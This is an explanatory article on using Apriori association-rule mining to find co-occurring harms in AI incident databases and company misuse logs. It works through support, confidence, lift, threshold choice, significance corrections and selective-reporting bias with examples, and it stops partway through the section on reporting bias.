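# Association-rule mining of AI incident reports and misuse logs

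## Incident records, association rules and the Apriori procedure

Association-rule mining is a method for finding features that tend to occur together in a large set of records. It produces a list of rules of the form "if A, then B", each with a few numbers that show how often A and B appear in the same record. The method comes from retail. Bar codes had made it practical for shops to store the contents of every basket, and Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, asked how a supermarket could find all the useful regularities in these records. Their opening example was a rule that 90% of purchases with bread and butter also include milk. A year later, Agrawal and Srikant (1994) published Apriori, which remains the textbook procedure, in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*.

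The procedure can be applied to more than groceries. An analyst can treat a news report about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager as a basket containing "chatbot", "minor" and "self-harm". Public collections now hold thousands of reports of harm involving AI systems, and AI companies keep internal records of misuse that outsiders rarely see. If two kinds of harm often appear in the same records, a count could reveal the pattern before any reader notices it. It is much less clear whether this works in practice, or whether anyone should trust the resulting rules when the records come from newspapers, volunteers and companies reporting on themselves. Nobody appears to have published an Apriori study of a general AI incident database. The nearest published work deals with automated-vehicle crashes, cyberattack reports and the side effects of drugs, so much of the evidence is by analogy.

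### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was modeled on aviation, where investigators archive accidents and near-accidents so that others can learn from them. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) described a collection of just over 1,000 documents from the popular, trade and academic press. All documents about one event share an incident number. Incident 3, on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, had 18 documents. Volunteers submit the material and human editors decide what to include. The editors' guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of which came from only 123 named contributors.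 Most contributors seem to just read an article and submit it.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, involves far less human handling. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news-intelligence service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly have followed) and unrelated news. Another model reads three of the articles and records the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. At the start of December 2026, the OECD showed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AIID's total.

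That figure makes the collection look somewhat better than it is. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a new event, and trend stories are included alongside single cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories. Co-occurrence counts from the raw entries would therefore reflect the amount of press coverage.

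The AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy") repository has a broader scope. It includes controversies as well as incidents, so an entry need not record an injury to anybody. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, open, public-interest initiative. The spreadsheet version can be filtered by location, industry, technology, system, type of transparency and impact, according to the description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. Researchers have mostly studied the repository by reading its entries. For example, *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) derived a taxonomy of privacy and ethical incidents through thematic analysis, in which people read entries and group them by recurring themes. Association-rule mining would supplement this slow manual process.

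The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AIID and doesn't collect its own. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech who released the tool with colleagues, told TIME that the AIID's lack of structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets". To address this, the tracker uses a language model to read the raw reports and classify each incident under several taxonomies. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents and warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample, so any pattern in it is only indicative.

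A misuse log is a company's internal record of the sessions or accounts that its staff or automated filters have flagged for breaking the usage rules. Unlike an incident report, a log entry doesn't depend on press coverage. The items might be the type of request, the kind of user and the tool in use. The company can treat either the session or the account as the record. Two harms in separate sessions of one account count as occurring together only if the record is the account.

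Outsiders get little from these logs beyond case studies and an occasional percentage. In an October 2025 update that Mengesha and colleagues quote, OpenAI stated that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Such conversations are not misuse, but the figure comes from the same kind of internal monitoring. It is the frequency of a single feature, so it cannot yield an association rule, which requires the number of users for whom that feature and another occur together.

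### From a report to a set of items

A record is one incident, or one logged session or account, reduced to a set of items. An item is one coded feature of the record, such as a type of harm, a kind of user or a failure mode (the way in which a system, its users or its deployment went wrong). Data miners call a record a "transaction". For the AIID, each record should be a numbered incident rather than a news article, because counting articles would count the Boeing crashes 18 times.

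The latest AIID entries show how coding can reduce an incident to a few items. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. In Incident 1498, Character.AI chatbots reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual, violent and self-harm content. A coder with a short list of items might record only "companion chatbot, minor, self-harm". Incident 1485, in which a woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a fake video of YouTuber MrBeast, could become "deepfake, fraud". Incident 1574, which involved explicit AI-generated images of students at an Illinois high school, could become "deepfake, minor". Incident 1571, in which California immigration attorneys were sanctioned over briefs with probable AI hallucinations, could become "fabricated text, court filing".

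Some incidents are harder to classify. AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* lists a more recent incident, number 1783, in which the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death. People sell and describe ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant, though the boy may well have used it as a companion. This record is grouped with the Character.AI case if all chatbots share one broad item, but not if companions and assistants have separate items. In a small collection, one such decision can determine whether a combination counts as frequent.

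Converting an incident report into a set of items loses information. Nearly every title in Atherton's list contains "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", but a set of items cannot record these qualifications because each item is either present or absent. The conversion also loses scale. Mengesha and colleagues found twelve AIID incidents from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm, and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, almost all of them in two composite entries. Association-rule mining counts each of the twelve as one record. A missing item is also ambiguous. If "minor" is absent, the victim may have been an adult, or the newspaper may not have given an age.

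Many coding schemes consist of questions with fixed sets of answers, rather than a list of items like a shop's products. The AI Incident Database's page on the MIT codes gives three such questions about cause: which entity was responsible (human, AI or other), whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each answer can simply become an item, such as "intent: unintentional", but answers to the same question then exclude each other. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker's models had to choose a single category within each taxonomy, so two categories from the same taxonomy can never co-occur, even if both fit the incident.

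### Support, confidence, base rate and lift

Ten invented records are enough to work through all the arithmetic. In these records, C stands for companion chatbot, M for minor, S for self-harm, D for deepfake, F for fraud, H for fabricated text and L for court filing.

| Record | Items |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, M, S |
| 2 | C, M, S |
| 3 | C, S |
| 4 | C, M |
| 5 | D, F |
| 6 | D, F |
| 7 | D, M |
| 8 | D, F |
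| 9 | H, L |
| 10 | H, L |

An itemset is any set of items that might occur together in a record, such as {C, S}. An association rule A → B is the statement "if A, then B" about two itemsets with no item in common. Write N for the number of records, n(A) for the number that contain everything in A, and n(A, B) for the number that contain everything in both. Then:

- support of A → B = n(A, B) / N
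- confidence of A → B = n(A, B) / n(A)
- base rate of B = n(B) / N
- lift of A → B = confidence / base rate of B = N × n(A, B) / (n(A) × n(B))

Support and confidence go back to the 1993 paper by Agrawal and colleagues, which allowed only a single item after the arrow. Agrawal and Srikant later dropped that restriction. Agrawal and colleagues used confidence to measure the strength of a rule and wrote that support "corresponds to statistical significance". They also had a commercial reason for requiring a minimum level of support, because a rule about a handful of purchases may not be worth a manager's attention. The commercial reason is sounder, since a minimum count is not a significance test, but it applies poorly to safety work, where a handful of records may be what an analyst needs to find.

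Four of the ten records contain a companion chatbot (C), and three of those also contain self-harm (S), so the rule C → S has a support of 3/10 = 0.3 and a confidence of 3/4 = 0.75. The confidence has to be compared with the base rate of self-harm, because 0.75 would show no association if three-quarters of all records contained self-harm. Three of the ten do, so the base rate is 0.3 and the lift is 0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5. Records with a companion chatbot mention self-harm two and a half times as often as records in general.

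A lift of 1 means that A and B occur together as often as they would if they were independent, and a lift below 1 means they occur together less often than that. Lift was introduced after the 1993 paper, but the paper already contains the idea behind it. Its algorithm multiplied the frequencies of single items to predict how often a combination would appear if the items were independent, and used the prediction only to decide which combinations to count.

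The reversed rule, S → C, has a confidence of 1.0, because all three self-harm records involve a companion chatbot. The base rate of C is 0.4, so the lift is 1.0 / 0.4 = 2.5, as before. Reversing a rule can change its confidence, but it never changes the lift, because exchanging A and B leaves the last formula unchanged.

The perfect score for S → C applies only to the records in the collection, each of which is there because somebody connected an AI system with a harm. The base rate is also a share of those records, not of the population, so the score does not mean that people who harm themselves have been talking to chatbots. Nor do the rules establish causation. C → S would look the same if chatbots drove users towards self-harm, if people already at risk sought out chatbots, or if reporters found that combination the most newsworthy.

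### Apriori step by step

Seven items can form 2⁷ − 1 = 127 non-empty itemsets, and each further item roughly doubles that number. Agrawal and colleagues noted that a supermarket can easily have more than 1,000 items, which makes far too many itemsets to count. Apriori avoids counting most of them by starting with small itemsets and no longer extending any that fall below the minimum support, which is a count of 3 in this example.

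In the first pass, the algorithm counts single items. C, M and D each occur four times, S and F three times, and H and L twice. H and L fall below the minimum, so the algorithm drops them.

In the second pass, Apriori joins the five remaining items into pairs, which gives ten candidates, and goes through the records to count them. CM, CS and DF each occur three times, MS occurs twice, DM occurs once, and the other five pairs never occur. Apriori therefore keeps only CM, CS and DF.

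The third pass starts with the same joining step. In general, the algorithm keeps the items in a fixed order and joins two surviving itemsets when they differ only in their last item. CM and CS share C, so they combine into CMS. DF cannot be joined with either pair. Before counting CMS, the algorithm checks every pair inside it and deletes it because MS did not survive. No candidates remain, so the search ends after 17 counts (seven single items and ten pairs) instead of 127.

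Deleting CMS without looking at the data is safe because an itemset can never be more frequent than any of its subsets. Every record that contains C, M and S also contains M and S, and only two records contain M and S, so CMS could not have reached 3. (It occurs in records 1 and 2, so its count is 2.) The same argument applies to itemsets of every size, so Apriori is an exact method. It omits only the itemsets that fall below the minimum the analyst set.

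Agrawal and Srikant give a slightly larger example, in which the surviving triples are {1 2 3}, {1 2 4}, {1 3 4}, {1 3 5} and {2 3 4}. Joining them produces {1 2 3 4} and {1 3 4 5}. Pruning removes the second because {1 4 5} is not among the survivors, which leaves one candidate to count. The 1993 algorithm built its candidates while reading the records, and would have generated five from a single record containing all five items. In Agrawal and Srikant's tests, the new method was about three times faster on small problems and more than ten times faster on large ones. This hardly matters for AI incidents, because an ordinary computer can count every pair and triple of a few dozen codes in a few thousand records without pruning. At that scale, the method's contribution is its thresholds, and the results depend on how the analyst sets them.

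Adding an item to the left side of a rule can raise or lower its confidence. Adding S to M → C raises the confidence from 0.75 to 1.0, while adding M to C → S lowers it from 0.75 to 0.67. There is therefore no shortcut for confidence like the one for support, so Apriori leaves confidence until the end.

### Generating the rules

In the last stage, the algorithm splits each surviving itemset of two or more items into a left and a right side in every possible way, and keeps the splits that reach a minimum confidence. It doesn't need to go through the records again because it has already counted every part of each surviving itemset. CM, CS and DF give six rules. The table also includes the two rules from H and L for comparison, although they do not reach this stage.

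| Rule | Support | Confidence | Base rate of right side | Lift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → S | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 2.5 | kept |
| S → C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | kept |
| C → M | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.88 | kept |
| M → C | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.88 | kept |
| D → F | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 2.5 | kept |
| F → D | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | kept |
| H → L | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 | discarded |
| L → H | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 | discarded |

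"Kept" assumes a minimum confidence of 0.7. At 0.8, only S → C and F → D would remain, so the output would show that self-harm incidents usually involve companion chatbots but would omit the converse.

The discarded rules have the highest lift in the collection. Whenever fabricated text appears, a court filing appears with it, and the other way round, without exception. Support throws both rules out in the first pass, before anything has measured how strongly the two items go together. Lowering the minimum count to 2 brings them back, but it also brings back MS and CMS, and the number of rules before any confidence filter rises from six to sixteen. In a real collection, with far more items, the flood is much worse. (The scarcity of court filings is an artefact of the example. Atherton's group for failures in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal records has 19 of the 148 incidents.)

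Rules also cannot be chained. M → C and C → S both pass with a confidence of 0.75, but M → S, which would link minors to self-harm, has a confidence of only 0.5 and support below the minimum. Agrawal and Srikant warn that X → Y and Y → Z can both hold while X → Z fails. Anyone who combines mined rules into an account of how a harm unfolds is therefore adding something that the counts do not establish.

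### What "before anyone names them" can mean

The claim that mining might reveal co-occurring harms before anyone has named them covers three situations, and the method is much more likely to succeed in some than in others.

Sometimes the items are on the coders' list and in the records, but nobody has commented on the combination. For example, coders have marked chatbots and self-harm for separate reasons, and no one has compared the two columns. Apriori is designed to find such combinations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lets people do something similar by hand, with filters on several fields at once for exploring correlations between types of risk and severities of harm, but the user has to think of the combination first. Apriori goes through all of them, including those that nobody would have thought to try.

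A harm that has no code is missing from the list of items. Suppose that in records 1 to 4 the chatbot had also fed a delusion of the user's. None of the seven letters stands for that, so no setting of the thresholds will make it appear. Mining can at most return C → S, and someone then has to read the three records behind the rule to notice what else they share. The rule is what drug-safety reviewers call a signal, a statistical association strong enough to justify human review but not yet a finding. Agrawal and Srikant would probably not have objected, since they called human guidance a necessary feature of any system built on their algorithms.

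Reinforcement of delusions is one theme in Atherton's group of chatbot incidents, alongside self-harm, dangerous advice and help with planning violence. An editor who reads the reports can add such a theme as soon as it comes up, whereas a fixed coding scheme can't include it until the scheme is revised. The trend-estimation method of Mengesha and colleagues has a related limit. It begins with a precisely worded question about one harm, and they state that it "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". Association-rule mining has the advantage of needing no such question, but someone must still list the items in advance.

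A pattern is **known to a few** when some people have seen it, perhaps families, clinicians, local reporters or a company's own safety staff, but neither the authorities nor the wider public have recognised it. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. The harm is diffuse, no claimant has the money to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having formally named the pattern. Mining could help people recognise a pattern like this sooner, but only if the incidents reached a database, which they never do in this example.

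Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton, who writes the AIID's roundups, to search local coverage for earlier incidents that outlets abroad had mostly ignored. Going by their titles, 14 of the 25 incidents in the political-influence group for May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. Apriori would readily produce a rule linking Kosovo with political deepfakes from these records. The rule would rediscover a pattern that Atherton had already noticed and that had prompted the search for more examples.

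A claim that mining came first should be checked against the date each incident entered the database, not the date it happened. Google's earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023, but the AI Incident Database (AIID) only added the failure, as incident 1546, in the middle of 2026. An analyst who sorted the records by event date would credit Apriori with three years of warning that no user of the database could have had.

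## How thresholds treat rare combinations and chance findings

A new kind of harm appears in only a few records at first, so Apriori's minimum support threshold filters it out when a warning would be most useful. Lowering the threshold catches the harm sooner but also lets in pairs of items that share a few records by coincidence. Both problems come from applying a threshold to small counts, so they would remain even if the records included every event.

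### How long a new harm stays below the threshold

Suppose a combination of harms occurs 40 times a year and 5% of cases are reported. The database gains two such records a year, so the combination takes about 1.5 years to reach a minimum count of 3, and by then it has occurred 60 times. If the analyst instead sets minimum support at 1% in a database of 1,500 records, the combination needs 15 reports, which takes 7.5 years, and by then it has occurred 300 times.

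These are averages. If reports arrive at random at a rate of two a year, the third has a 42% chance of taking more than 1.5 years to arrive and a 10% chance of taking more than about 2.7 years.

The 7.5-year figure also depends on the database staying the same size. Atherton's roundup listed 148 additions to the AIID in three months, or nearly 600 a year. At that pace, the 1% threshold rises by about six records a year while the combination gains only two, so the combination never reaches it. In a growing database, a 1% threshold eventually tests whether a harm makes up 1% of new entries, and this combination makes up only about a third of a percent.

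Complete reporting would shorten the wait for an analyst who uses a fixed count, but not for one who uses a percentage if every kind of incident had been equally underreported. If all 40 cases reached the database each year, a count of 3 would take about four weeks. But if the database had been receiving 5% of every kind of incident and now received all of them, it would hold 30,000 records instead of 1,500. A 1% threshold would then be 300 records, which would still take 7.5 years to reach at 40 cases a year.

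*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a real collection of about this size, an export of the MIT AI Incident Tracker from June 10, 2026. It contains 1,498 incidents in seven domains. The largest domain, malicious actors, has 567 incidents, and the smallest, socioeconomic and environmental harms, has 24. Under a 1% threshold, Apriori could produce a rule about the smallest domain only if at least 15 of its 24 incidents shared another item.

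In retail data, a support threshold can exclude most rare associations. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Support Thresholds, Not Algorithms, Limit Rare-Association Recovery in Co-Purchase Networks*, searched two collections of grocery baskets for rare associations, which they defined as pairs of product categories that appeared in fewer than 1% of baskets and had a lift above 2. With a minimum support of 0.1%, the lowest they tried, Apriori recovered 22% of these pairs in one collection and 28% in the other. A statistical filter without a support threshold recovered 100% and 80%. Ranking Apriori's candidates by lift helped only a little, because most of the missing pairs had never become candidates.

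The percentages probably don't apply to AI incidents. The larger grocery collection has 3.2 million baskets, so 0.1% of it is more than 3,000 baskets, while 0.1% of the MIT export is one or two incidents. Removing the threshold from grocery data still leaves plenty of evidence about many of the rare pairs, but with AI incidents it may leave only two or three reports.

### What a lower threshold lets in

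Take two items that each occur in 2% of the 1,498 records, or about 30 records, and have nothing to do with each other. That frequency is realistic, since the two smallest domains in the export have 24 and 42 incidents. The expected number of joint records is 1,498 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.6. The actual number varies around this roughly as a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, so the chance of three or more is

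1 − e^(−0.6) × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6²/2) ≈ 0.023.

Twenty-four categories that can occur together form 276 pairs. If all of them were like this one, with a 2.3% chance of reaching a minimum count of 3 by coincidence, about six would reach it. Each would have a lift of at least 5, as high as that of the rule about fabricated text and court filings in the ten-record example.

Somebody can read the 18 or so reports behind six false pairs in an afternoon, and if the rules are only signals, that may be worth doing to catch a real pattern early. But the number of false pairs grows quickly with the number of items. A hundred items at the same frequency form 4,950 pairs, of which about 114 would pass by chance.

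Allowing longer rules enlarges the search much more. With d items there are 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1 possible rules. Each item can go on the left, go on the right or stay out, which gives 3^d arrangements. A rule needs items on both sides, so the formula subtracts the 2^d arrangements with an empty left side and the 2^d with an empty right side. This subtracts the completely empty arrangement twice, so the formula adds 1 back. The seven items of the ten-record example allow 1,932 rules, and 24 items allow about 282 billion.

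Three unrelated items that each appear in 2% of records would hardly ever appear together in three records, so a false three-item rule is more likely to be a genuine pair with an unrelated item attached. If a genuine pair appears together in 100 records, an unrelated item at 2% will turn up in about two of them on average, and in three or more about a third of the time. With 22 other items to choose from, one genuine pair would produce about seven false three-item rules. Webb (2006), in *Discovering significant rules*, gives the example of "pregnant, data miner → oedema" (swelling caused by fluid), which is about as strong as "pregnant → oedema" because the profession adds nothing to the prediction.

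Webb also tested rule-mining software on data in which every possible rule was false. He generated 100 datasets, each with 10,000 records and 100 random yes-or-no variables, and asked the software for the best 1,000 rules in each. It returned 1,000 every time, even when each rule had to pass a conventional significance test at the 5% level.

### High confidence without any association

A minimum confidence threshold does not reliably remove these rules, because a high base rate can produce high confidence on its own. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) gives the example of an imaginary patient database in which 70% of patients have no heart disease. The rule "coffee → no heart disease" has a confidence of 0.7 in that database, but a lift of exactly 1.

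A rule can even pass both thresholds when B is less likely with A than without it. Suppose that A is missing from one of 1,000 records and B from another. They occur together in 998 records, so support and confidence are nearly perfect, although they overlap slightly less than independence predicts. Hämäläinen and Webb report that the top 197,183,686 rules by minimum support and confidence in Covtype, a standard test dataset, were all negative associations.

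Webb found that the problem mainly affects dense data, in which every record has an answer to every question. In sparse data, such as shopping baskets, high support and confidence usually indicate a positive association. AI incident reports coded with a fixed set of questions are more like dense data such as Covtype than like shopping baskets.

Rules based on few records can also reach high confidence by chance. The malicious actors domain accounts for 38% of the incidents in the MIT export. If an unrelated item occurs in only four records, there is a 16% chance that at least three of them fall in that domain, which would give the rule linking the item to the domain a confidence of 0.75 or more. Lift corrects for the base rate but not for chance. In Hämäläinen and Webb's imaginary database, only one patient takes pine bark extract, and that patient happens to have no heart disease. The resulting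 rule has a confidence of 1.0 and the highest lift possible for that outcome.

The grocery data show the same weakness on a large scale. Han and colleagues recovered every rare association when they ranked pairs by lift alone, partly because they had used lift to define those associations. In the smaller collection, 89% to 93% of the pairs that only this ranking selected occurred together less often than the statistical filter's model predicted. That model accounts for how often each category is bought alongside anything else, so its prediction is a stricter baseline than the simple independence behind lift.

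### Lower thresholds for selected items

In 1999 Bing Liu, Wynne Hsu and Yiming Ma proposed giving each item its own minimum support. An itemset only has to reach the lowest threshold among its items. An analyst could require three records for anything that involves self-harm and 15 for everything else. One item out of 24 forms 23 pairs with the others, so at the frequencies used above, chance would produce about 0.5 false pairs on average instead of six.

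Somebody has to choose the items in advance. The method therefore suits harms that people already fear and want to track in new settings, but it helps little with harms whose importance nobody has recognised.

Rare-itemset mining searches among combinations that Apriori would discard. Agnello, Ansaldi and colleagues (2021), in *RECKONition*, applied such a method to descriptions of workplace accidents held by Italy's national accident insurer. They reasoned that the rarest words, such as the names of specific injuries, may carry the most meaning. But the rarest words in the reports also included typing errors and placeholders for missing values, so they added a second cut-off to exclude anything too rare. The rules they display come from a few sentences they wrote themselves, so it is unclear how many rules from the real reports would hold up.

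### Testing a rule against chance

A significance test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that independent items would overlap at least as much as the observed ones do. Analysts conventionally accept a rule if its p-value is 0.05 or lower. Brin, Motwani and Silverstein brought the chi-squared test into rule mining in 1997, according to Hämäläinen and Webb. For each of four groups (both items, only A, only B, neither), the test squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers of records and divides the square by the expected number. It then adds up the four results. Brin and colleagues kept the smallest itemsets whose total exceeded a critical value.

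The chi-squared test works badly for rare items. By an old rule of thumb, every expected count should be at least 5, and two equally common items in the MIT export would each need about 87 records to meet that. For the pair with 30 records each and three in common, the test gives a p-value of about 0.0016. The true probability is about 0.02, more than ten times higher, so an analyst who relied on the test would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence from three shared reports.

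Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It holds the frequencies of A and B fixed and counts what share of all possible arrangements would give an overlap at least as large. It also shows that a rare pair is not necessarily a weak one. If two items each occur in only two of the 1,498 records, and these are the same two records, the p-value is 1 in 1,121,253. A minimum count of 3 would discard that pair without a test. (Someone should still check that the two records do not describe one event.)

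A new combination of familiar items is harder to detect. Suppose chatbots appear in 150 records and self-harm in 75. If the two were independent, we would expect 7.5 records to contain both, and the overlap has to reach about 13 before it is significant at the 5% level. No single minimum count suits both situations, which is a good reason to replace it with an exact test when the dataset is small enough.

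Some pairs are too rare to reach statistical significance, however strong the association. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, consider a pattern that occurs in five of 1,000 records, all five of which belong to a class that makes up half the data. The rule has a confidence of 100%, but its p-value is 0.062, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 and is the lowest possible with five records and that base rate.

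### Correcting for the number of tests

Testing one pair at the 5% level carries a 5% risk of a false finding if the items are unrelated, and testing 276 pairs repeats that risk 276 times. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. For 276 pairs the new limit is 0.00018, and the pair whose items have 30 records each needs six joint records to pass instead of three. At two joint reports a year, collecting the extra three takes another year and a half.

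The number of joint records a rule needs depends heavily on how many rules the analyst counts as tested. Correcting for all 282 billion possible rules would require 12 or 13. In *Layered Critical Values*, Webb (2008) proposed different limits for different parts of the search. In the version Hämäläinen and Webb describe, the analyst divides the 5% equally among itemset sizes, then divides each share among the itemsets of that size. Pairs are few, so each gets a fairly generous limit, but long combinations are so numerous that each gets a very strict one. The method may therefore miss a genuine pattern that appears only when many items occur together.

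| Requirement for a pair with 30 records per item | Joint records needed | Wait at two reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of 3 | 3 | 1.5 years |
| Bonferroni, 276 pairs | 6 | 3 years |
| Layered limits, all itemset sizes | 7 | 3.5 years |
| Bonferroni, all possible rules | 12 or 13 | 6 to 6.5 years |
| Minimum support of 1% | 15 | 7.5 years |

The 1% threshold requires more reports to detect a combination than any correction in the table, and it does not filter out combinations that occur often only because their individual items are common. An analyst who searches only for pairs and tests them properly needs far fewer reports than one who relies on a conventional percentage threshold.

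Researchers disagree about whether enough patterns survive a Bonferroni correction. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025), a paper on random models for testing mined patterns, says the correction has too little statistical power to be useful for this sort of search. Webb argued in 2006 that people overlooked it because they wrongly assumed no rule could survive it, though his 2008 paper accepts that such adjustments may discard many true patterns. The disagreement is mostly about effect size, since a strong association in a large dataset survives almost any correction but a weak or new one often doesn't.

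A less strict option, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted rules. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and accepts every rule up to that point. Liu and colleagues consider this kind of control more suitable for rule mining because rule mining is exploratory. It also suits incident review better than Bonferroni, since a safety team can tolerate a few false leads as long as most of the list is worth reading.

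### Holdout data and shuffled records

Holdout testing splits the records in two. The analyst searches one part freely, picks a limited number of rules and tests only those on the other part. If the search yields ten candidates, the analyst corrects for ten tests instead of 276 tests or 282 billion tests.

Splitting the data leaves fewer reports for both searching and testing. A combination that appears in only three reports cannot appear twice in each half. For AI incidents, a natural split would be to search the older records and test on the newer ones, which would also show whether a pattern persists, but the analyst would have to wait for new cases before confirming anything. A pattern that passes once may also fail on later data. In the smaller grocery collection, Han and colleagues found that on average only 63% of the pairs their filter had accepted in the earlier baskets were still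 significant in the later ones, compared with 51% of pairs chosen by lift.

In a randomisation test, the analyst uses all the records and shuffles one item's entries across them, which destroys any real link but keeps the item's frequency. The analyst then counts how often the shuffled data show an overlap as large as the real one. To correct for multiple tests with the Westfall-Young method, the analyst records the smallest p-value in each shuffled dataset and sets the limit so that only 5% of the shuffled datasets contain a p-value below it. Related rules rise and fall together in the shuffles, so the method does not correct for them as if they were separate tests.

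Liu and colleagues compared the approaches on artificial datasets of 2,000 records with one planted rule. The rule covered 400 records, 60% of which belonged to a class that made up half the data. Shuffling detected the rule in almost all of the 100 datasets, Bonferroni in 44 and holdout testing in fewer still. Every method found the rule when that 60% share was raised to 70%, and none did when it was lowered to 55%. Without a correction, the planted rule always turned up, but so did false ones. The planted rule covered a fifth of the data, much more than a new AI harm would, so these detection rates are a poor guide to rare combinations, though the ranking of the methods is more likely to hold.

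Shuffling was up to tens of times slower than direct correction in those tests, and much of the later research tries to make it faster. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024), for example, uses only a small number of resampled datasets. Computing time is not a serious obstacle for 1,498 incidents and a few dozen codes, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.

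Choosing what to hold fixed during the shuffle is harder. A composite report that covers many cases might carry 12 codes, which would add a joint record to each of 66 pairs. Hämäläinen and Webb describe swap randomisation, which preserves the frequency of each item and the number of items in each record, so that long reports do not create associations merely by being long. Testing whether a third item adds anything to a genuine pair requires a separate test. Shuffling also cannot correct for events that nobody reported, because it uses only existing records.

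### Surprising rules and reliable rules

A rule can pass all these checks and still be obvious. In *DiSARM*, Liu and Kashima (2026) looked for rules that were both reliable and surprising in three collections of shopping baskets. When they gave GPT-5.1 a sample of the baskets and asked for significant but non-obvious rules, only 44%, 10% and 2% of its suggestions passed a corrected test on holdout data. Their method mined all the baskets set aside for the search, tested the rules, and then had the model rate how surprising each one was. Of the rules this method selected, 100%, 74% and 84% passed the final test.

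The combined method's rules were more reliable but less surprising. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave them average scores of 2.0, 2.8 and 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4, 4.3 and 4.0 for GPT-5.1's direct suggestions. Some of those suggestions may have been real. In the collection where only 2% passed, they appeared in about 0.1% of the nearly 2,000 holdout baskets, or roughly two baskets, so there was very little to test. Liu and Kashima acknowledge that their method may discard rare associations for this reason. That holdout set had more baskets than the entire MIT export has incidents.

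## What selective reporting does to a rule

Significance tests can show that a pattern in a set of records is unlikely to be a coincidence, but not that it exists outside those records. If journalists are far more likely to cover incidents with some combinations of features than others, those combinations will pass the tests, and collecting more records will only make the biased estimates look more precise.

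### How unequal reporting changes confidence

If 100 of 1,000 events that involve A also involve B, the true rate of B given A is 0.10. If half of the events with both features reach the database, but only a tenth of those with A alone, the database holds 50 records with both and 90 with A alone. The rule A → B therefore has a recorded confidence of 50/140, or about 0.36.

The chance that an event of a given kind enters the records at all is its reporting probability. Write c for the true rate of B given A, s₁₁ for the reporting probability of events with both A and B, and s₁₀ for that of events with A but not B. Then:

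recorded confidence = c·s₁₁ / (c·s₁₁ + (1 − c)·s₁₀)

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. The answer is still 0.36 if 0.5% of joint events and 0.1% of the others reach the database. If the database misses nearly all events, a rule takes longer to appear because support builds up slowly, but its confidence is not biased as long as the database misses the same share of both kinds of event.

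The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the rate divided by one minus the rate. Selective reporting multiplies the true odds by s₁₁/s₁₀. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and joint events are five times as likely to reach the database, so the recorded odds are 5 to 9.

The bias can also hide a rule. If B actually accompanies A in 75% of cases, but cases with both are only a seventh as likely to be recorded as cases of A without B, the recorded confidence falls to 0.30. That is below most analysts' thresholds, so they would discard the rule. This could easily happen when victims are ashamed of B or a company has reason to conceal it.

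### How strong the bias would have to be

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI incidents. But an analyst can divide the recorded odds by the odds at a suspected true rate to find how unequal the probabilities would have to be to produce a given rule.

In the ten-record example, the rule from companion chatbots to self-harm had a confidence of 0.75, and self-harm had a base rate of 0.30. Suppose that companion chatbots make no difference to self-harm and that its true rate is 0.30. Among events involving a companion chatbot, the odds of self-harm are then 3/7 in reality but 3 in the records. For selective reporting to produce this gap, events involving both a companion chatbot and self-harm would have to be seven times as likely to be recorded as those involving a companion chatbot without self-harm.

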